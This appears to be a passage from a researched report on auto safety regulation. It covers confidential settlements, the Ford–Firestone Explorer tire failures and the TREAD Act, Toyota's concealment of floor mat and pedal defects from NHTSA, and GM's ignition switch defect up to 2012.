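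The lawyers in *Howard* could show Ford's papers to NHTSA, but many people who sue carmakers can't do this. Before a trial, a judge may issue a protective order limiting who can see the documents the two sides exchange. If the case settles, the company may pay on condition that the injured person and the lawyers never discuss the facts.

The Center for Auto Safety (2015) gave an extreme example from before NHTSA existed. GM paid $125,000 to settle *Petry v. General Motors*, a 1962 lawsuit over the Chevrolet Corvair's heater. In return, the victim's lawyer, Edward Wolfe, gave GM the whole file, including sworn testimony from GM employees, and promised to keep silent. Wolfe also had to rewrite the complaint so that it no longer blamed the heater's design. Anyone who looked up the case later would find a claim about one badly built car. In November 1971, NHTSA concluded that the heaters in all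 Corvairs from 1961 to 1969 were defective.

Secrecy has some legitimate uses. Companies hand over documents more readily if their competitors won't see them, and injured people may want privacy. NHTSA (2016) accepted this in guidance to lawyers and judges, but argued that secrecy terms should never stop anyone from giving the agency safety information. Some commenters on a draft said NHTSA could demand what it wanted from the manufacturer. The agency answered that it first has to learn there is something to ask for, and that some settlements forbid people to tell it anything. It recommended a clause that expressly lets both sides share safety information with the government. Chrysler had already agreed, in a 2015 consent order, to use its best efforts to include one.

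The guidance isn't binding, and the clause only permits people to come forward. As the Center pointed out, NHTSA still can't know that a confidential settlement exists unless someone mentions it. A victim who has sued and been paid has little reason to write to a regulator.

The Center also accused Ford and Firestone of routinely demanding confidentiality when they settled claims over tires that came apart on the Ford Explorer.

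### How the Explorer's tires failed

Ford launched the Explorer, a sport utility vehicle (SUV), in 1990 and fitted most Explorers with Firestone tires, mainly the ATX and later the Wilderness AT. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) gives the fullest technical account of what went wrong with the tires.

These tires have two steel belts under the tread, stacked with rubber between them. The edges of the belts flex every time that part of the tire meets the road, and rubber sticks poorly to the bare steel at the cut ends of the cords. Small cracks can start there and spread around the edge of the tire, then inward between the belts. If a crack grows large enough, the tread and upper belt tear away from the rest of the tire, usually at high speed. Engineers call this tread separation. The driver may lose control even if the tire holds its air,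 especially if a rear tire fails.

Tire makers had understood the problem since the 1970s. They put a strip of rubber called a wedge between the belt edges to reduce the strain. NHTSA found that Firestone's wedge was generally thinner than those in competing tires. Cracks took years to grow, so a new model could seem fine for a long time. Tires from the plants in North Carolina and Quebec rarely failed before they were about three years old.

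### What Firestone and Ford each had

Firestone received its first claim over an American crash in October 1993, and the first fatal crash it heard of happened in April 1995. Ford's warnings came mainly from abroad. In July 1997 Ford began receiving complaints about tread separations and crashes in Saudi Arabia and other hot countries in the Middle East, and later in Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. Engineers from both companies went to the Middle East in June 1999. Firestone blamed the failures on low tire pressure, poor repairs and owners keeping tires too long, and it expected more failures.

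Ford then offered Explorer owners in these regions free replacement tires from other manufacturers. None of the countries had a recall law, but the campaigns closely resembled American safety recalls. Ford did not tell NHTSA about them until the summer of 2000, after the agency had opened an investigation. Salsitz alleged that Firestone had asked Ford to keep quiet about Saudi Arabia because Firestone feared scrutiny in the United States. A Ford vice president said the company had seen no need to alert the government, because the roads and weather in those countries were unusual.

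Ford had reason to doubt that explanation, since parts of the United States are also very hot. In March 1999 it asked Firestone how the tires were doing in the United States. Firestone replied that they performed "exceptionally well", and cited the low rate at which customers returned them. In September the two companies began collecting Wilderness tires from dealers in four southwestern cities. They gathered 243 but cut open only seven to look for separation between the belts. Six had it, and one had a crack three quarters of an inch long. In April 2000 Firestone told Ford that the survey had "revealed no deficiencies". Ford was about to close its inquiry when NHTSA opened one on May 2.

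Returns were the wrong measure because customers bring back tires that wear badly or vibrate, while someone whose Explorer has rolled over is more likely to call a lawyer. Firestone recorded those cases separately, as claims for injury or for property damage beyond the price of the tire. NHTSA relied on the claims, which gave a very different result. From 1995 to 1997, Ford had put about 2.4 million Goodyear tires on new Explorers, and about as many Firestone tires of the same size. Firestone had received 486 claims of tread separation on those vehicles, and Goodyear had received one.

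Ford could not easily have made that comparison from its own files because, according to Salsitz, it kept no safety records on the Explorer's Firestone tires and left the monitoring to Firestone. Ford had the foreign complaints, but Firestone held the American claims, and when Ford asked about the tires in the United States, Firestone sent it the less revealing numbers.

Firestone also changed the tires. In March 1998 it began making the wedge thicker and using a different rubber, which it described as part of its "continuous improvement". In August 1999, concerned that the rubber between the belts was too thin, it restored the thickness it had used in the early 1990s. That concern is hard to reconcile with what Firestone told Ford in April 2000, although the design changes alone don't prove that the company thought the older tires were dangerous. On the available evidence, some of its staff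 may have failed to recognise the danger and others may have concealed it.

NHTSA also missed a warning. In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm told the agency about 21 cases of tread separation, according to Salsitz's complaint. The agency opened its investigation almost two years later, when it knew of 90 reports and four deaths. By March 2001 Firestone's claims database alone included 74 deaths linked to the suspect tires. By September, complaints from all sources covered 192 deaths and more than 500 injuries. The agency had not confirmed the cause of each crash, and some of the increase came from people who reported older crashes after the tires made the news.

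### Each company blames the other

On August 9, 2000, Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires and estimated that 6.5 million of them were still in use. The recall covered all ATX tires of one size, but only the Wilderness tires of that size made in Decatur, Illinois. Claims had been most frequent for the Decatur tires.

That December Firestone named four causes. Two were the design of the tire's shoulder and the way the Decatur plant bonded the rubber to the belts. The other two were the heavy weight of a loaded Ford Explorer and Ford's recommended tire pressure of only 26 pounds per square inch. An underinflated tire runs hotter, which weakens the bond between the belts. Just Auto reported that Sanjay Govindjee, a Berkeley engineer hired by Firestone, also concluded that there was no single cause. Firestone further argued that the Explorer was more likely than other SUVs to crash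 once a tread came off.

Ford blamed the tires. Tom Baughman, a Ford engineering director, testified that the 15-inch Wilderness tires were "not robust" against variations in pressure, load and speed, according to Public Citizen's *Ford, Firestone Officials Took Narrow View When Recalling Tires*. In May 2001 Ford said it would replace the remaining Wilderness tires on its vehicles, about 13 million, at an estimated cost of $3 billion.

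NHTSA declined to settle the dispute, but its evidence favored Ford on the main point. The Goodyear tires used on the same Explorers hardly ever failed. After a tread separation, Explorers crashed and rolled over at almost the same rate as other SUVs, though the agency had few other SUVs to compare. Firestone was partly right about load and pressure, because the same tires failed more often on Explorers than on Ford's Ranger pickups, which generally carried less weight on better-inflated tires. The tires probably had too little margin for error, and the Explorer reduced it more than a lighter vehicle would have.

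In October 2001 NHTSA made an initial decision that Wilderness tires of two sizes made before May 1998 had a safety defect when fitted to SUVs. Firestone had insisted the tires were safe but announced a replacement program the same day, according to Modern Tire Dealer's *NHTSA says Firestone tire replacement program satisfies its concerns* (2001).

### Early warning reports

Congress passed the TREAD Act within three months of the first Firestone recall, and several of its provisions correspond to specific failures in the case. Manufacturers must now tell NHTSA when they conduct a safety campaign abroad on vehicles or tires like those they sell in the United States. The early warning reports give the agency claims data it used to get only by asking. According to CBS News, the maximum fine rose from less than $1 million to $15 million. That was still small compared with the $3 billion Ford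 expected to spend on tires.

Every quarter, a large carmaker reports how many vehicles of each model it has built and how many complaints, property damage claims, warranty claims and field reports it has received. It sorts these into about twenty broad categories, such as steering, brakes and airbags. It lists each claim involving a death or injury separately, with basic facts such as the date and the part of the vehicle that the claimant blames. Tire makers file similar figures, including the number of tires that customers return.

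NHTSA analysts can then look for a model with an unusual number of claims. This would probably have worked for the Explorer, since the difference between 486 and one is obvious without any knowledge of belt wedges. NHTSA began receiving data from all the major tire makers in December 2003, and its review of the data contributed to a recall of another Firestone tire, the Steeltex, in 2004.

A car is harder to monitor this way because it has thousands of parts. If a bracket wears through a brake hose, the resulting claims are counted with those for worn pads and squealing discs. A dangerous fault that affects one car in ten thousand may not noticeably raise the total. Reports of the same fault can also be split between categories if one owner complains about the engine and another about the electrical system.

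The entries for deaths leave out most of what an investigator would want. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) explained that companies keep the police report and other records until NHTSA requests them in a "death inquiry," as it did for most of the summaries GM filed on deaths possibly linked to its ignition switches. Some smaller companies have to report only deaths, so a product that maims people without killing them may escape notice for years. The Center also cited the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who found in 2015 that NHTSA was not checking whether manufacturers' reports were complete.

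Even a complete early warning report covers only what has gone wrong on the road. It omits a company's own crash tests, measurements and reasons for design changes, and these omissions proved important in Toyota's case.

### Toyota's floor mats

Toyota cars had two mechanical faults that could make them accelerate or keep their speed when the driver did not want them to. In one, a loose rubber floor mat slid forward and trapped the accelerator pedal at or near full throttle. In the other, the pedal itself stuck partway down because a plastic that an American supplier had used inside it could bind. The main source for both is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota admitted was true.

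In 2007, NHTSA began investigating floor mats in the Lexus ES350 and suspected several other models. Toyota's engineers found that many of these cars had little or no space between the floor and a fully pressed pedal, which made it more likely that a mat would trap the pedal. The company kept this from the agency and negotiated a recall of just 55,000 mats, with no changes to the cars. Someone at Toyota wrote in an email that recalling the pedals could have cost more than $100 million. The engineers then adopted an internal guideline of at least 10 millimeters of clearance, but applied it only when Toyota fully redesigned a model, about every three to five years.

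On August 28, 2009, a floor mat meant for a larger Lexus trapped the accelerator pedal of an ES350 near San Diego. Someone in the car called 911 and said the accelerator was stuck and they had no brakes at more than 100 miles an hour. The car crashed, killing all four people in it.

NHTSA soon pressed Toyota to recall eight models, chosen mainly from complaints the agency itself had collected. Toyota resisted at first, as it had in 2007, then agreed to recall exactly those eight. Its own tests that autumn showed that the problem affected other models too. The Corolla, one of its best-selling cars in America, had no clearance and ranked worst in one comparison. A company document described clearance of 10 millimeters or less as "high risk". Toyota did not give NHTSA these results, and the Corolla stayed out of the recall until January 2010.

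### The sticking pedals

Toyota already knew about the sticking pedals from reports in Europe in 2008 and early 2009 that described "uncontrolled acceleration". Its engineers had concluded, at least preliminarily, that the pedals had a safety defect. Toyota sent repair instructions to its European distributors and told the supplier to change the plastic in new pedals, but it did not inform NHTSA.

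Around the day of the San Diego crash, Toyota's quality staff in California sent a memo to Japan calling a sticking pedal in an Arizona car "critical". A worried employee at the American sales company then compiled a list of 39 warranty cases that might involve the same fault. The list, rated highest priority, reached the group in Japan that decided on recalls. On September 17, about three weeks after the memo, Toyota reproduced the problem in a pedal from an American car.

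Toyota staff in Japan then hid the pedal problem. On October 5 Toyota ordered new pedals for American cars as an "urgent" change and told its supplier to scrap the old stock. About two weeks later the recall group and engineers canceled the order. They had staff tell the factories verbally, with instructions to put nothing in writing. Toyota admitted that it did this to stop NHTSA from learning about the pedals.

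In November Toyota told NHTSA about a few reports of sticking pedals, but left out the European repairs, the earlier American cases and the canceled order. On November 25, when Toyota announced its floor mat remedies, a spokesperson said the company was "very, very confident" that it had addressed the issue. In December it stopped its American sales company from sending dealers a bulletin about the pedals, because NHTSA would have received a copy. It also restarted the design change, but classed it as "minor" so that the agency would not notice. That allowed the supplier to keep using up the old pedals.

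Some employees objected. On January 16, 2010, Irv Miller, a senior public relations executive in the United States, urged colleagues in an email to come clean, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2014), a consulting firm. Toyota finally told NHTSA about the pedals that day, but its presentation to the agency three days later played down the European reports and omitted the early American ones. An employee who had been at the meeting then read the European reports and reportedly exclaimed, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told." The remark comes from a written account of a conversation, so the wording may not be exact.

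Toyota recalled the pedals on January 21. It told the public and Congress that it had first learned of the American cases in October 2009 and acted within 90 days. It corrected the date only in March, when NHTSA was investigating whether the recall had been late.

### The 2014 agreement and its monitor

In a deferred prosecution agreement signed on March 19, 2014 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014), Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion, then the largest penalty of its kind for a carmaker. Prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud for misleading its customers. The TREAD Act had made it a crime to mislead NHTSA about deadly defects, but conviction requires proof of specific intent to mislead, and the law offers some protection to people who correct a false report in time. The agreement did not protect individual employees from prosecution, but prosecutors charged none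 of them.

The agreement also placed Toyota under an independent monitor for three years. The monitor had to review whether Toyota's public statements about safety were accurate, whether information about American accidents reached its engineers and its senior safety staff in North America, and whether its staff were writing field reports as the early warning rules required. Carmakers have to give NHTSA certain field reports, but Toyota could have exploited a gap in this rule, because the agency may never see a fault that an employee describes in an ordinary internal message instead.

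Prosecutors chose the monitor, though Toyota paid for it, and Toyota had to adopt every recommendation unless prosecutors agreed to an exception. Employees could contact the monitor anonymously. But the monitor could not judge whether Toyota's decisions about recalls were right, and it had authority only over Toyota's activities in the United States, while the group that had canceled the new pedals was in Japan. The monitor's reports went to Toyota and the prosecutors, so the public had little way to judge whether the arrangement worked.

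Toyota said it had made fundamental changes since the recalls, including giving its regional operations more autonomy. A judge dismissed the charge in October 2017, two months after the monitoring ended, according to Automotive Fleet's *Toyota's Unintended-Acceleration Criminal Charge Dismissed* (2017).

### The alleged electronic fault

Toyota admitted to hiding problems with mats and pedals, but not that its electronics could make a car speed up, which many owners believed had happened to them. In these cars, a computer opens the throttle in response to signals from the pedal instead of a cable, so a software error could in theory open it without the driver pressing the pedal.

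NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate. In February 2011, after about ten months, they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous, high-speed acceleration drivers described, but warned that failing to find such a fault in a complex system does not prove that none exists. Ray LaHood, then Secretary of Transportation, nevertheless announced that electronics were not to blame.

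Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines, disputed this in an Oklahoma court in October 2013. The case concerned a 2005 Toyota Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Barr had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, and testified that a small corruption of the computer's memory could shut down the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. He said that Toyota's safeguards would not reliably catch this, and that NASA had wrongly believed the memory could correct such errors by itself.

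Barr's testimony is good evidence that the software was badly designed and could fail in this way, but weaker evidence that it did fail in Bookout's car. The failure he described might leave no trace, so it is hard to confirm or rule out. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled on confidential terms before the jury decided on punitive damages.

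## The GM ignition switch, 2001–2011: stalling engines and airbags that did not deploy

From 2002 until late 2006, GM fitted several small cars, mainly the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. This stopped the engine and disabled the front airbags. The fault often left a trace, unlike the alleged fault in Toyota's software, because the Cobalt's crash recorder stored the position of the key. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept an airbag from inflating. The lawyer who ran GM's compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the switch, according to CTV News.

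Much of the evidence about GM's staff comes from a statement of facts that the company admitted in 2015. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York attached it to its *Verified Complaint* (2015). The statement uses job titles instead of names, but other sources identify the engineer in charge of the switch as Ray DeGiorgio.

### How a loose key disabled the airbags

When a driver turns the key to Run, a spring-loaded plunger inside the switch drops into a notch, called a detent. The key can't turn back to Accessory, the position for using the radio with the engine off, unless something forces the plunger out. GM specified that this should take a turning force, or torque, of 20 newton-centimeters (N-cm), give or take 5. The minimum, 15 N-cm, is roughly the torque of a 1.5-kilogram weight hanging one centimeter from the center of the key.

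McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) reports that engineers took apart a switch from a 2005 Cobalt and measured a torque of only 9.24 N-cm, about three-fifths of the specified minimum. A new replacement switch with a longer plunger took 17.57 N-cm to turn. In May 2012 GM staff tested cars in a salvage yard and found that most from model years 2003 to 2007 had switches below the minimum.

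General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of slides for the committee that decided on the recall, shows how little force it took to turn the weak switch. A fob and three keys weigh 92 grams. When a test car hit a bad pothole at 25 mph, the jolt made them pull, for an instant, like a weight of 2.66 pounds. A switch with 10 N-cm of torque turns at about 2 pounds, while one at the specified minimum of 15 N-cm holds until at least 2.7. The comparison is rough, because the test car was a Cadillac and a brief jolt differs from a steady weight. But it suggests that an ordinary set of keys could turn the weak switch, and that a switch within the specification would probably have held.

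The key made the problem worse because its ring hung in a slot and could slide to one end, where it pulled with more leverage. A driver's knee could also knock the keys, though the Cobalt left a large man more room between knee and key than GM's Malibu or Cruze did. The main difference between the Cobalt and those cars was that its switch turned more easily.

When the key slipped to Accessory, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The sensing diagnostic module, the computer that triggers the airbags, also shut down. In the crashes GM studied, the car typically ran off the road or hit something small, and GM's staff suspected that the weight of the keys or the driver's knee then turned the switch. Moments later the car hit something bigger, such as a tree, with no working front airbags. A non-deployment is an airbag's failure to inflate in a crash that should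 have triggered it.

GM's slides list 23 alleged airbag non-deployments in Cobalts and the nearly identical Pontiac G5 from model years 2005 to 2007. The recorders had stored Accessory or Off in 14 cases, Run in eight, and nothing in one. The switch therefore accounts for most of these cases, but perhaps not all.

### The 2002 approval

DeGiorgio had settled the specification by March 2001 and sent it to the supplier, Delphi. In 2001 and early 2002, Delphi tested early versions of the switch and repeatedly marked the torque "Not OK". A July 2001 GM report on the pre-production Ion also noted "low detent plunger force".

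In early 2002 Delphi told DeGiorgio that the switch was still too weak, but warned that strengthening it could put pressure on other components, delay production and raise costs. DeGiorgio replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell". He did not want to compromise the switch's electrical performance or slow the schedule, so he told Delphi to "maintain present course", even though there was "still too soft of a detent". In March he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt.

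Phillip Thomas read 619 pages of GM documents for *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (The Truth About Cars, 2014). He wrote that GM left quality control to Delphi and that Delphi did not check the switches' torque. That may be true of production switches, but GM has since admitted that Delphi tested the prototypes and that the prototypes failed.

According to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), engineers had drawn up a stronger switch with a longer plunger in 2001, and GM adopted it five years later. The Center complained that Valukas, in his inquiry for GM, had interviewed nobody about the choice of the shorter plunger.

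Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved the weak switch, and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013. Other GM engineers had known before production that the switch moved too easily. Some employees also understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work if the key moved out of the Run position. People at GM therefore knew both facts before the company sold its first Ion, but apparently nobody connected them.

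### The committees of 2004 and 2005

Customers began complaining almost as soon as the Ion went on sale. GM employees who drove early Ions and Cobalts also reported stalls, and some traced the problem to the key.

In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into changing the cars it had yet to build. The proposals went to two committees. One of them, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, brought together engineers from different vehicle systems to catch problems in one system that affected another, according to the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (Valukas, 2014). But its engineers missed that the ignition switch could turn off the airbags.

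GM's engineers considered adding a second detent, which they called a partial solution. Moving the switch higher on the steering column and driving it through gears would have been a "sure solution". DeGiorgio resisted changes to the switch itself because it was already "very fragile", according to The Truth About Cars. A presentation on March 1, 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month without changing anything. The engineers had concluded that every proposal would cost too much, take too long and still not fully prevent the key from turning, so none was "an acceptable business case".

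The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance disagreed. He thought suddenly losing power steering and power brakes could be dangerous, and that GM should fix the switch whatever it cost. His colleagues overruled him. He was not thinking of the airbags either.

In February 2005, while the inquiry was still open, GM sent dealers an advisory about stalling in the Cobalt. It correctly blamed the low torque and told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. GM did not send the advisory to customers.

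In May a quality manager opened a second inquiry, pointing out that GM was having to buy back Cobalts. This time the engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key with a small hole, starting with 2007 Cobalts. The key ring would then have hung closer to the center and pulled with less leverage. The engineers later dropped the idea, although it would have cost less than a dollar a car.

Journalists reviewing the Cobalt had also turned off the engine by accident. In June two GM safety executives drove one and found that a driver's knee could easily switch off the engine. GM then acknowledged the problem publicly but told a newspaper that it did not consider it a safety issue. A writer at the Cleveland Plain Dealer found it "pretty funny" that anybody would pretend the problem did not affect safety.

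According to General Motors, its product investigations group, which handled cars already on the road, opened its own investigation on June 23 and closed it on June 28. Before closing it, the group took the matter to the first stage of the recall process, where managers decided it raised no safety concern. Neither the investigators nor the managers seem to have realized that the airbags would lose power too.

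Late that year GM sent dealers a service bulletin offering a plastic insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. Dealers gave inserts only to customers who complained, and about 430 people received them between 2005 and 2014.

Many committees had discussed the switch, but Valukas could not identify anyone who had made the final decision, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. One habit that made responsibility hard to trace was what GM staff called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then nobody carried it out.

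### Whether a stall is a safety defect

GM's engineers knew the Cobalt stalled but classed this as a "customer satisfaction" problem, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). They reasoned that the driver could still steer to the side of the road. But a stall cuts the power steering, which makes the wheel much harder to turn, and it can happen in fast traffic.

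This classification made it acceptable to consider cost. A carmaker must recall a car with a safety defect whatever the repair costs, but it can reasonably refuse to spend money fixing a minor annoyance. Valukas told the senators that GM's committees had debated cost because their members did not understand that the problem was a safety defect.

GM eventually paid only about 90 cents more per switch for the stronger design, plus $400,000 for new tooling, according to The Truth About Cars. At those prices, putting it in all 778,563 cars that GM first planned to recall would have cost about $1.1 million, while GM estimated that the recall would cost $41.3 million. In 2005 the engineers did not know that GM would face that bill, but their reasoning would have been sound only if stalling was harmless.

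The Center for Auto Safety argued that GM must have known stalling was dangerous. In 1976 a federal judge, June Green, had ruled against GM over a faulty fuel part that made cars stop running. She found that the driver had to abandon the car in traffic or try to pull over, and that both were dangerous. Other carmakers had issued about 300 recalls for stalling. GM's own senior recall committee approved one on May 26, 2004, six months before the first inquiry into the Cobalt. An electrical fault could stall some 2002 Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys, and GM wrote in its recall notice that a crash could follow without warning. NHTSA had surveyed 76 owners of these vehicles, and all considered stalling a safety hazard.

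A GM engineer could honestly have believed it was an open question whether the Cobalt's stalling was a safety defect. A driver could restart a Cobalt by turning the key back, while an Envoy might not restart at all if the fault had damaged its engine computer. NHTSA had also agreed with GM that a stall was not automatically a safety defect. The Center for Auto Safety's *NHTSA GM Ignition Switch Chronology* dates a GM filing on that agreement to October 2004.

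The wording of the 2005 bulletin is harder to defend. In February GM had told dealers that the Cobalt could "stall". The day-to-day manager of product investigations had that word left out of the later bulletin, even though he knew customers would use it, so dealers who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. GM admitted that he did this to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. He may only have wanted to avoid another argument with the regulator, so this doesn't prove he thought the cars were dangerous. But it was still withholding information, and it began years before GM's investigators understood the connection with the airbags.

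GM undermined the distinction in March 2010, when it recalled Cobalts because a different fault could disable their power steering. It told NHTSA that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The ignition switch could also disable power steering, along with several other systems, but GM did not recall it. Nine days after the steering recall, Brooke Melton, who was 29, died in a crash in Georgia in a 2005 Cobalt whose key had moved to Accessory. The claim in that case was that she had lost power steering, so it did not depend on the airbags.

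### Two switches with one part number

In April 2006, after many complaints from colleagues, DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger and a stronger spring. He also chose to keep the old part number, contrary to GM's normal practice. Anyone comparing the two switches would have had to take them apart to tell the difference. The new switch probably reached the factory around November 2006, but GM could not later establish the date.

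The unchanged part number misled investigators. By August 2011, a GM engineer who tracked airbag non-deployments had noticed that they seemed to occur only in 2005 to 2007 Cobalts. GM's records showed the same switch in the 2008 model. Investigators reasoned that a faulty switch would have caused the same problem in the later cars, so they looked for an electrical fault instead.

In early 2012 the lead investigator asked DeGiorgio whether anything had changed that might explain the pattern, and DeGiorgio said nothing relevant had. That May, the salvage yard tests showed the torque rising partway through the 2007 model year, which baffled the investigators. They learned the reason in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them.

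Other facts made the switch look like a poor explanation. The Ion had the same switch, but GM knew of only two possible non-deployments in Ions that fit the pattern. The Ion's airbag module stopped recording when it lost power, so a crashed Ion held no record of its key's position. Reports of stalls and non-deployments had also fallen sharply from the 2005 Cobalt to the 2006 model, before GM changed the switch, and its staff could not explain the drop.

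Valukas told the senators that DeGiorgio had concealed the redesign by keeping the old number. Yet GM's internal records documented the change, and other engineers knew about it. One wrote in March 2007 that DeGiorgio had increased the plunger's force. DeGiorgio later testified, in a lawsuit brought by Melton's family, that he had been unaware of any change, although he had signed the approval. It remains unclear whether he meant to hide the change or ignored a rule about paperwork, but either way the investigators didn't find the records that would have solved their problem.

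Because the switches shared a part number, mechanics also could not tell which one was in the box. In May 2014 GM had to recall more vehicles because they might have received a faulty switch as a replacement.

GM finally changed the slot in the key to a hole in 2009, for the 2010 Cobalt. An engineer involved wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea".

### Outsiders link the switch to the airbags

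In July 2005, 16-year-old Amber Marie Rose died in Maryland when her Cobalt crashed and its airbags did not inflate. CTV News calls hers the first death attributed to the switch, although GM has since admitted that two people died in Ions in 2004 after similar failures. NHTSA sent crash investigators, who reported in February 2006 that the Cobalt's key had been in the Accessory position but did not yet link this to the airbags' failure.

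In October 2006 two teenagers died when a 2005 Cobalt hit a clump of trees and its airbags did not deploy. A Wisconsin state trooper named Young reported in February 2007 that the key appeared to have been in Accessory, "preventing the air bags from deploying". He had found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while people drove them, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. He concluded that the ignition switch's low torque had probably let the key turn.

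In April, Indiana University investigators who examined the same crash for NHTSA reached a similar conclusion, though they listed other possible causes. They found six complaints and attached GM's service bulletin to their report. These outsiders used public complaints, a recorder and a bulletin GM had sent to its dealers. GM's engineers could have consulted the same material, but the company took five more years to reach the same conclusion.

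GM had several chances to act on the defect earlier. In spring 2007, after NHTSA asked about airbag complaints, GM assigned an engineer to track the crashes. The product investigations group brought the matter into the first stage of the recall process that May, then did no more work on it. Two years later, the supplier of the airbag module examined one from a crash that had killed two people. At a meeting with GM staff, including an in-house lawyer and a member of the investigations group, the supplier said that the key had registered as Off at one point and that this might explain why the airbags had failed.

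By early 2011 GM's lawyers could see that several claims involved an "anomaly" in the switch. GM's outside lawyers also warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so long. In July the in-house lawyers took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the investigations group, because they thought the problem was getting too little attention. GM did not assign anyone to investigate it until then.

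### What GM's reports told NHTSA

NHTSA had received much of the same information. Between 2003 and 2013 GM filed about 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled, about 90 of which involved at least one death, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). The Center for Auto Safety counted 19 death reports from 2004 to 2007 about parts probably related to the switch, and NHTSA followed up on 17.

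The early warning system has no category for ignition switches, so GM filed its reports under several headings. A mother and her four-year-old daughter drowned in May 2004 after their Ion stalled in floodwater, and GM filed their deaths under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It used the same heading for an employee's report that a knee had switched off a Cobalt on a highway. It filed a similar report about a Pontiac under "Electrical" and the service bulletin under "Steering". NHTSA's contractors made mistakes too. They filed one owner's complaint, about an Ion that had shut off at 65 mph, under headlight switches.

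GM named no component in its summary of the Wisconsin crash. It filed the summary in January 2007, a month before the trooper finished his report, so it may not have had a better answer at the time. When NHTSA asked for more in June, GM sent the underlying documents, including the trooper's report. Two NHTSA employees read them that year, and neither noted the trooper's explanation. One, an airbag specialist, saw that the key had been in Accessory but concluded that the airbags had failed because too much time passed between the first impact and the last. NHTSA's defects office told the auditors that its staff never reviewed the Indiana University report.

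In November 2007 a NHTSA panel considered whether to investigate why airbags had not deployed in crashes of the Cobalt and the Ion. A staff member had linked 29 crashes, 4 deaths and 11 injuries to the problem. The panel declined and left no written reason. According to staff, its members thought the airbags had not deployed because the drivers wore no seat belts and the cars had left the road. Leaving the road could also shake the key out of Run, but the panel's explanation did not seem to point to a defect, because carmakers program airbags not to inflate on rough ground.

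The airbag specialist argued against investigating because complaints about airbags not deploying were about as common for similar cars. Ford's recall office had reasoned in much the same way about the Pinto.

A senior NHTSA official wanted to "jump on" the issue because people had died. The office assigned one employee to monitor it, but that person left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 two staff members read a report on another fatal Cobalt crash in which the key had been in the accessory position. Neither passed on the findings. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, and the Cobalt ranked second in number of injury reports and fourth in number of death reports.

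### The 2015 audit

The inspector general blamed these failures mainly on how the defects office worked. Three of the employees who screened airbag complaints had no training in airbags, and one had joined the agency to work on child seats. By 2014 one person made the first check of about 330 complaints a day, usually spending only seconds on each, and set about 90 percent of them aside. Supervisors seldom reviewed the work. Staff also preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall. Some thought they had to find the cause of a problem before proposing an investigation, and in this case they did not understand the cause.

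In 2012 GM began sending NHTSA most of its field reports in a newer Microsoft Word format, which the agency's sorting software could not read. Over the next two years the agency received 13 reports of airbag problems in Cobalts that may have involved the switch, but its staff reviewed only one of them before the recall.

Staff for Republican members of a House committee blamed the recall crisis on NHTSA's lack of "focus and rigor", according to *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (Steinzor, 2015). NHTSA replied that GM had concealed information critical to its 2007 decision. The audit did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it should have. GM did not tell the agency that the prototypes had failed their tests, or that its bulletin deliberately avoided the word "stall". These facts would have helped NHTSA, but the trooper's report alone gave it good reason to investigate.

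NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to train its staff. In a follow-up to an earlier audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan but had not carried it out.

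## The GM ignition switch, 2012–2018: delay, the Valukas investigation and prosecution

In the summer of 2011, GM assigned an investigator to find out why Cobalt airbags were failing. By March 2012 he had made little progress. He suspected an electrical fault and asked for more help from electrical engineers. Two weeks later, a group of GM engineers went to a salvage yard to look for the fault, and somebody there noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt. The group sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales made for weighing fish, and used them to measure the force it took to turn the keys in several cars.

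One of the electrical engineers then searched GM's records and found the 2005 service bulletin and complaints about loose keys. The next day he told his boss that the ignition switch was probably why the airbags had failed. His boss told the day-to-day manager of product investigations and the safety attorney, an in-house lawyer who advised engineers on recalls. These details and most of what follows on 2012 and 2013 come from GM's statement of facts for the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

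Better measurements on May 22 confirmed the engineer's explanation. From then on, several people at GM knew that many of its cars had a weak switch and that the switch could disable the airbags. GM told NHTSA about 20 months later, on February 7, 2014.

### Outside the recall process

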